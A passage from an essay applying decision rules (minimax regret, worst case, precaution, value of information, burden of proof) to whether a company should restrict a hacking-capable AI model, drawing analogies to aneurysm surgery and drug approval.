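That midpoint depends almost entirely on the top of the range, because the bottom is close to zero. If the top fell below 0.199 percent, the regret rule would favour leaving the model in use. The two rules disagree when the top is between 0.1 and 0.199 percent. At 0.15 percent, the worst-case rule favours restriction, because the expected loss is $125 million with restriction and $150 million without it. The regret rule favours leaving the model in use, because the largest regret from doing so is $25 million, compared with $49.5 million from restricting it.

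The regret rule's result for an aneurysm also depends on which published rates are included. For a man with a 5.7 cm aneurysm, those rates run from 0.7 to 9.4 percent a year. The midpoint is about 5 percent, so by the American cost standard the rule favours surgery. But the 9.4 percent comes from veterans who were ill or had refused an operation. If his doctor leaves it out and uses the pooled estimate of 3.5 percent as the upper limit, the midpoint falls to 2.1 percent, just below the break-even rate for EVAR, and the rule favours waiting.

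Someone therefore has to decide which figures count as possible. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, argue that a yes-or-no answer is too rigid. They suggest giving each state of the world a weight from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs in the set of possible states. Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to one.

If the company considers only the two ends of its range and gives the 1 percent hazard a weight of 0.1, the weighted regret of leaving the model in use is $45 million, and the company should leave it in use. With a weight of 0.2, the weighted regret is $90 million, and the company should restrict the model. Weights let the company avoid treating each hazard rate as either possible or impossible, but choosing between 0.1 and 0.2 seems as hard as choosing a probability.

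The list may also be incomplete. *Dark Speculation* argues that nobody can conceive of all the relevant events for advanced AI. Dominitz and Manski propose adding a catch-all state for everything missing from the list and setting limits on how bad that state could be. The company would then have to justify those limits.

Planners for climate change and natural disasters often use robust decision making, which tests each option across many possible futures and against several measures of success. Ziosi and colleagues note that there has been little testing of whether such methods suit advanced AI. The result here would also depend on which futures the company chose. If it tested hazard rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, leaving the model in use would be better in about two-thirds of them, though not on average.

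### Can precaution forbid every option?

The precautionary principle is similar to the worst-case rule, but people interpret it in different ways. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the European Union's General Court has read it as requiring authorities to put public health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. On that reading, the $50 million monthly cost might matter little.

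The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions create dangers too. If a principle forbids any step that might lead to disaster, it can forbid both acting and doing nothing. For example, restricting an AI model might keep it from people who would have used it to find and fix a serious flaw.

Suppose restricting the model could raise the monthly chance of a different $100 billion attack by as much as 0.5 percentage points. A ban on taking any risk of such an attack would rule out both options. Under the worst-case rule, the company should now leave the model in use, because the expected loss from restriction would rise from $550 million to $1,050 million.

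*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the consequences of error in a much larger decision, whether countries should sign a treaty to halt progress toward AI far more capable than people. The result of wrongly continuing is human extinction. A country that wrongly halts could lose economic, scientific and medical benefits, and fall behind countries that ignore the treaty, including in military power. Both errors are serious, but they are not equally bad, and a principle based only on whether an option is dangerous cannot distinguish between them.

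Sunstein proposes a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that this principle would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence that it threatens human survival. The principle works best when only one option could end in catastrophe. If both options could, officials still have to judge how bad and how likely each catastrophe might be.

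### When is more information worth paying for?

The company could try to learn the hazard rate instead of choosing a rule that works without it. If its belief is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, there is a two-thirds chance that the rate is below the break-even level. If it is, the company would lift a restriction it would otherwise have kept, saving an average of $39 million a month. If the rate turned out to be higher, the company would keep the restriction, as it would have done anyway, and save nothing. Learning the rate would therefore be worth an average of $26 million a month.

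A study that reliably showed only whether the hazard was above or below 0.1 percent would be worth as much to the company as one that showed the exact hazard.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added medical tests, which can give wrong results, to their method and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the higher one. Between the two, the doctor should test first because the result could change the treatment.

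Suppose a study of the AI model correctly shows whether the hazard is above or below the threshold 80 percent of the time. Its value falls from $26 million to about $11 million a month, because the company will sometimes lift the restriction on a dangerous model. If the study is right only 60 percent of the time, it is worth nothing, because the company should restrict the model whatever the result.

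The value of information also depends on the decision rule. Under the worst-case rule, the company would pay nothing even for a perfect study, because the study might find that the hazard is 1 percent, and the company would then restrict the model and expect to lose the same $550 million. A company that follows this rule may therefore never find out that a restriction was unnecessary. Under the regret rule, a perfect study would remove all $49.5 million of possible regret.

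Doctors may face a similar problem when they don't know how likely a disease is. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* analyses how they should choose if they dislike unknown probabilities. That dislike makes testing more attractive if they would otherwise leave the patient untreated, and less attractive if they would otherwise treat.

Some choices are good across a wide range of hazard rates, so learning the rate would add little. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that wants more computing power for safety research and can take it from its customers or from research on more capable models. One plan takes the computing power from customers and uses more of it early. This plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in another. Both results are within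 one percentage point of those from the best plan Gan tested. These figures come from assumptions rather than data, but within the model a regulator could choose the plan without knowing which scenario was right.

### Keeping the option to change course

In 1974, the economists Arrow and Fisher showed that an irreversible decision has an extra disadvantage if better information may arrive later. Their example was wilderness that a developer might destroy. Leaving it alone has an option value, which is what people gain from being able to choose again once they know more.

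Published model weights are similar, because a developer can't take them back. If restriction costs $80 million a month, the break-even hazard is 0.16 percent. Restriction then loses an average of $7.7 million a month, so the company might decide to publish the weights immediately.

Suppose the company waits a month, learns the true hazard, and continues the restriction only if the hazard is above 0.16 percent. It then gains an average of about $435 million over the next 11 months compared with publishing immediately. A one-month delay that costs $7.7 million would be worthwhile even if the company had only a 2 percent chance of learning the hazard in that time.

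A company has less reason to wait before releasing a hosted model, because it can still restrict the model later. However, it cannot undo an attack that happens in the meantime.

Greater uncertainty can also be a reason to experiment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how a business should adopt AI when it doesn't know how good the technology will become. If the possible outcomes become more spread out but their average stays the same, waiting and running a small trial with limited losses both become more valuable, while the value of committing fully right away does not change. Whether the business should wait or experiment depends on how much it would learn from the trial.

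The losses from a business trial are limited to what the company puts into it, but the losses from a trial of a model skilled at hacking are not, because one person with access could attack organisations outside the trial.

### Is staged access like surveillance?

A company that widens access to a model in steps is doing something close to surveillance of an aneurysm. Surveillance works because aneurysms usually grow little between scans, the scans show the growth, and surgeons can usually operate before a rupture.

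If the rupture rate doubles with every half centimetre of growth, it would rise by only about 40 percent between scans three months apart, even for an aneurysm growing 1 cm a year.

AI capability grows faster than that. METR measures it by the 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time human experts need for tasks that a model is likely to complete half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on a set of mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow by 78 percent in three months and tenfold in a year.

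Nobody knows how the hazard changes with the time horizon. If it rises in proportion to the horizon, a company that reviews its restrictions once a year will use an estimate up to ten times too low. However, most of this growth comes from new models, which a company can test before release, whereas a surgeon cannot stop an aneurysm from growing between scans.

Growth in AI capability is easier to measure than the capability itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the time horizon never changed by more than 10 percent. But differences between the people METR timed could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current pace.

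Equal growth in the time horizon may also represent unequal growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how hard 228 tasks were for people and for 26 AI models. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

People outside the companies see less of the evidence. Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports one of them, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025,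 with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Reviews would need to be more than twice as frequent at the top of that interval as at the bottom.

Jackson and colleagues want numerical thresholds for AI risk so that people can tell when they are approaching one. A time horizon is a number, but researchers have not linked it to a rate of attacks. Counting attacks at each stage wouldn't help much either, since ruling out a hazard above 0.1 percent a month would take 3,000 months without an attack. A stage of limited access can reveal weak safeguards and minor misuse, but it cannot show that the hazard is low enough.

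Companies can restrict a hosted model within hours and without the risk of death that aneurysm surgery carries. This advantage over surgeons helps only if they notice the danger before an attacker has finished. Companies also learn about a model's danger by widening access in stages, and each stage exposes the public to more of that danger, whereas scanning an aneurysm doesn't make it larger.

### How quickly should access grow?

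Society can learn about a technology by using it or by waiting. Using it more may spread an irreversible danger, while waiting delays the benefits. Economists disagree about whether this trade-off favours faster or slower adoption. Gan contrasts two models of the problem. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption is gradual because people learn about the risks over time, while in Gans's, learning from use generally favours faster adoption.

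Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company knows more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. The best policy limits how much the technology can expand in each period, and the regulator adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. No other policy gives a better guarantee against the worst combination of the company's knowledge and motives. A company that expands more slowly than the limit does so to keep the option of stopping, which also benefits the public.

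But the regulator sets the limit using its own estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous. The policy therefore protects the public if a company hides information or acts selfishly, but not if the regulator's estimate is wrong.

The regret rule can give a share of users to admit without using a single probability. If b is the break-even hazard, and L and H are the bottom and top of the range, Manski's formula for dividing patients between two treatments becomes

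share admitted = (b − L) / (H − L).

| Highest hazard the company can't rule out | Share of users to admit |
|---|---|
| 1% a month | 10% |
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.1% or less | Everyone |

In the first row, admitting 10 percent of users reduces the largest possible regret from $49.5 million to $44.6 million. Manski proposes a similar approach to new drugs in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval*. Manufacturers could sell a limited amount during long trials, and regulators would raise the limit as the evidence improved.

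The formula assumes that the benefits and the expected harm both rise in proportion to the number of users. That is reasonable for many drugs, because one patient's bad reaction doesn't hurt another patient. But a single attacker could harm people everywhere. If attackers could easily get into the first 10 percent of users, most of the danger would come in the first stage, and the shares in the table would be too high.

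### How large should a safety margin be?

A company with a safety margin acts before its best estimate reaches the break-even level. With a tenfold margin, it would restrict the model in the example once its estimate passed 0.01 percent a month.

The right size for the margin depends on how uncertain the hazard rate is. If belief about the rate is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1 percent, the mean is about 4.6 times the median. A company that uses the median as its best estimate therefore needs a margin of about a factor of 4.6 just to match a comparison of expected harms.

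The margin must also allow for growth in the hazard. If the hazard doubles every 3.6 months and the company reviews it once a year, the margin must be about ten times larger, or about 46. The company would then restrict any model with a median estimate above about 0.002 percent, close to the bottom of the original range. With reviews every three months, a margin of about eight is enough, and the limit rises to about 0.012 percent. More frequent reviews therefore let a company keep more models in use at the same level of safety.

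Regulators could instead set a fixed limit on the hazard. The AI Futures Project, a research group, gives the example of a 1 percent monthly limit on the existential risk each company creates, as judged by outside assessors. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks under what conditions a regulator could guarantee that risk stays within such a limit without delaying AI development by more than 12 months.

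The guarantee has to hold for every level of safety-research productivity that the regulator can't rule out. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Even if a company used all its computing power for that research, each halving of the danger would take 2.9 months. The regulator can guarantee its limits on both delay and risk only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. If it might be only half as productive, the regulator has to allow a longer delay or a higher risk. The assessors would also have to measure the hazard itself, which nobody knows how to do.

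### Who should have the burden of proof?

If the developer has the burden of proof, the model stays restricted unless the developer can show that the hazard is below 0.1 percent a month. If the party seeking restriction has the burden, the model stays in use unless that party can show that the hazard is higher. Estimates range from 0.001 to 1 percent, so neither side can prove its case, and whoever assigns the burden decides the outcome.

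The standard of proof also matters. In the example, the chance that the hazard is above the line is only one in three, so a regulator who had to show that this was more likely than not would fail.

Pauker and Kassirer's formula gives a better standard. Restriction gains an average of $145 million a month if the hazard is above the line and loses an average of $39 million a month if it is below. The regulator should therefore restrict the model if the chance that the hazard is above the line is more than 39/(145 + 39), or about 21 percent.

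*Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* compares a guilty verdict to aggressive treatment and a not-guilty verdict to surveillance. Criminal courts require strong proof because convicting an innocent person is a terrible mistake. In the AI example, failing to restrict a dangerous model does more harm than restricting a safe one, so restriction should require weaker proof. Manski similarly criticises medical research for relying on the usual statistical tests, which treat the two kinds of error unequally without considering how much harm each would do.

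A good reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have most of the evidence. If a regulator ignored any claim that outside reviewers couldn't check, a company would have to choose between keeping its evidence secret and releasing its model. But a safe model has to be able to meet the standard. If regulators accepted only a record without attacks as evidence, a developer would need the same 3,000 months of it, and no model would ever pass.

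Officials may also keep asking for more proof, because they don't pay the $50 million a month that the restriction costs. Manski's proposal for drugs would reduce that problem by letting the manufacturer sell to some patients while the evidence was inconclusive, so neither side would lose completely for lack of proof.
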